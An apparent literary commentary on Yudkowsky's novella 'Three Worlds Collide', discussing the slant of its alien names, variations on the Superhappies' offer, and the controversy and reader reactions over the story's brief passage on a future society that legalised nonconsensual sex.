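The name "Babyeaters" also influences readers. It sounds like propaganda, and a crew that wanted peace might have called them "Winnowers" instead. But it also makes the practice sound milder than it is, because "baby" suggests a creature that doesn't yet know what is happening to it. The story's own correction, "preteens", sounds worse because preteens can argue for their lives. A reader who pictures babies may think that Babyeaters and humans differ only over when a life begins to count. "Pebblesorters" is slanted too, since it names a whole civilisation after the thing humans find silliest about it.

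If the Superhappies asked for consent and accepted a refusal, they would be much less menacing, and a reader could turn down their offer without wanting to destroy anything. Human children would still be a problem. In the fourth part, Akon can't stop thinking about a ten-year-old with a broken finger whose doctors only partly numb the area. That child would surely accept the Superhappies' offer. Adults could answer that children would also accept a dinner of sweets, but they would have to explain what good the remaining pain did.

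In the last variation, Huygens is empty. Refusing the Superhappies would then mean losing a star and some wormholes, but no lives. If we weigh only deaths against the loss of pain, refusal would be better as long as losing pain is bad at all. Readers who accepted the offer only to save the fifteen billion would presumably change sides, but those who thought life without pain would be an improvement would not. In the original story, both groups give the same answer for different reasons, so a reader's preference for the Normal Ending doesn't reveal what they think about suffering.

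### The law that Akon's generation repealed

The legalisation of nonconsensual sex in the fourth part takes up less than a page, but it caused more trouble than any other detail in the novella. Akon calls the old law "the Prohibition" and supposes people were bored when a man could flirt with a woman and know that she wouldn't force herself on him. The Confessor says his generation objected because of "a memory of disaster", and then gives up explaining. In the epilogue he admits that he raped and murdered a girl when he was seventeen, so he knows from experience what Akon can't imagine.

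Akon and the Confessor use different words for the same change. Akon speaks of nonconsensual sex, and the Confessor says "our children legalized rape". The first phrase may lead a reader to picture something mild and odd, while the second brings to mind the real crime.

The passage was meant to make readers feel how strange real moral change would be. Yudkowsky had argued a month earlier, in "Eutopia Is Scary", that a better future would contain things that would shock people now, just as the present would shock people from earlier centuries. Akon's society has almost no war or hunger, and readers like him, so they can't easily dismiss his opinions as barbaric. The passage also prepares readers for the Superhappies' offer, because if humans have already changed this much on their own, it is harder to say which further changes would make them stop being human.

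Yudkowsky expected some trouble and ended the instalment with a note saying that sex with someone who has said no is rape, and that he supports the law on this. In the comments he explained that he imagined a society that had moved the boundaries of consent without abolishing them. There would still be places where "no" meant no, and an unwanted kiss might feel more like having a naked photo of oneself posted online. He acknowledged that none of this was in the story. He also admitted to a hidden motive related to a different story. The subject dominated the discussion more than he had hoped, though the reaction was milder than he had feared.

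Many readers proposed explanations that would make the law harmless. One suggested that to these people "rape" meant something like a tickle fight. Another compared sex in Akon's world to conversation, which people can start without permission and others can end by walking away. A third imagined pocket robots that could repel any attack. Another reader objected that these explanations missed the point, since the future was supposed to be shocking.

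A woman who had been reluctant to comment wrote that the author should have thought about what rape means, as a way to torture and dominate women, before "tossing it off" in a badly explained line about how well adjusted the future was. Another commenter thought the example would make many women too uncomfortable to treat it as a hypothetical, a problem the typical male reader wouldn't have. This objection is practical as well as moral, because a thought experiment that some readers find too painful to consider calmly doesn't test them in the same way as everyone else.

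The passage made readers think about how far values might change, but it is a poor example of what Yudkowsky wanted to show. If people in Akon's time no longer suffer from unwanted sex, the facts have changed more than the values, and readers can still condemn the same harm. If people still suffer from it, Akon's society has got worse. Yudkowsky needed a change that readers would abhor at first and accept once they understood it, but the passage left out everything that might have led them to accept it.

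Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the story's law legalising rape. One commenter thought the law was meant to be abhorrent for the same reason as letting the Superhappies change humanity further. Another thought that people who had already given up the right to refuse sex had no grounds to complain when aliens imposed something on them. A third sided with the Superhappies partly because humans who had legalised rape didn't seem worth defending.

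History offers few parallels to the change that Akon describes. Many of the changes that shocked older generations gave people more control over their own lives, and the law on sex has mostly moved the same way. English courts, for example, didn't clearly recognise that a husband could rape his wife until 1991. The Confessor gives a better example when he says that he watched all four of his grandparents grow old and die, and didn't protest because he thought it was normal. Readers in 2009 also thought it was normal, and might wonder how Akon's generation would judge them.

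In 2013, in the only comment on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Interlude with the Confessor*, a reader called Edmund asked whether Yudkowsky's thinking about consent had changed, and whether the chapter would have been better with a longer discussion of the subject or none.
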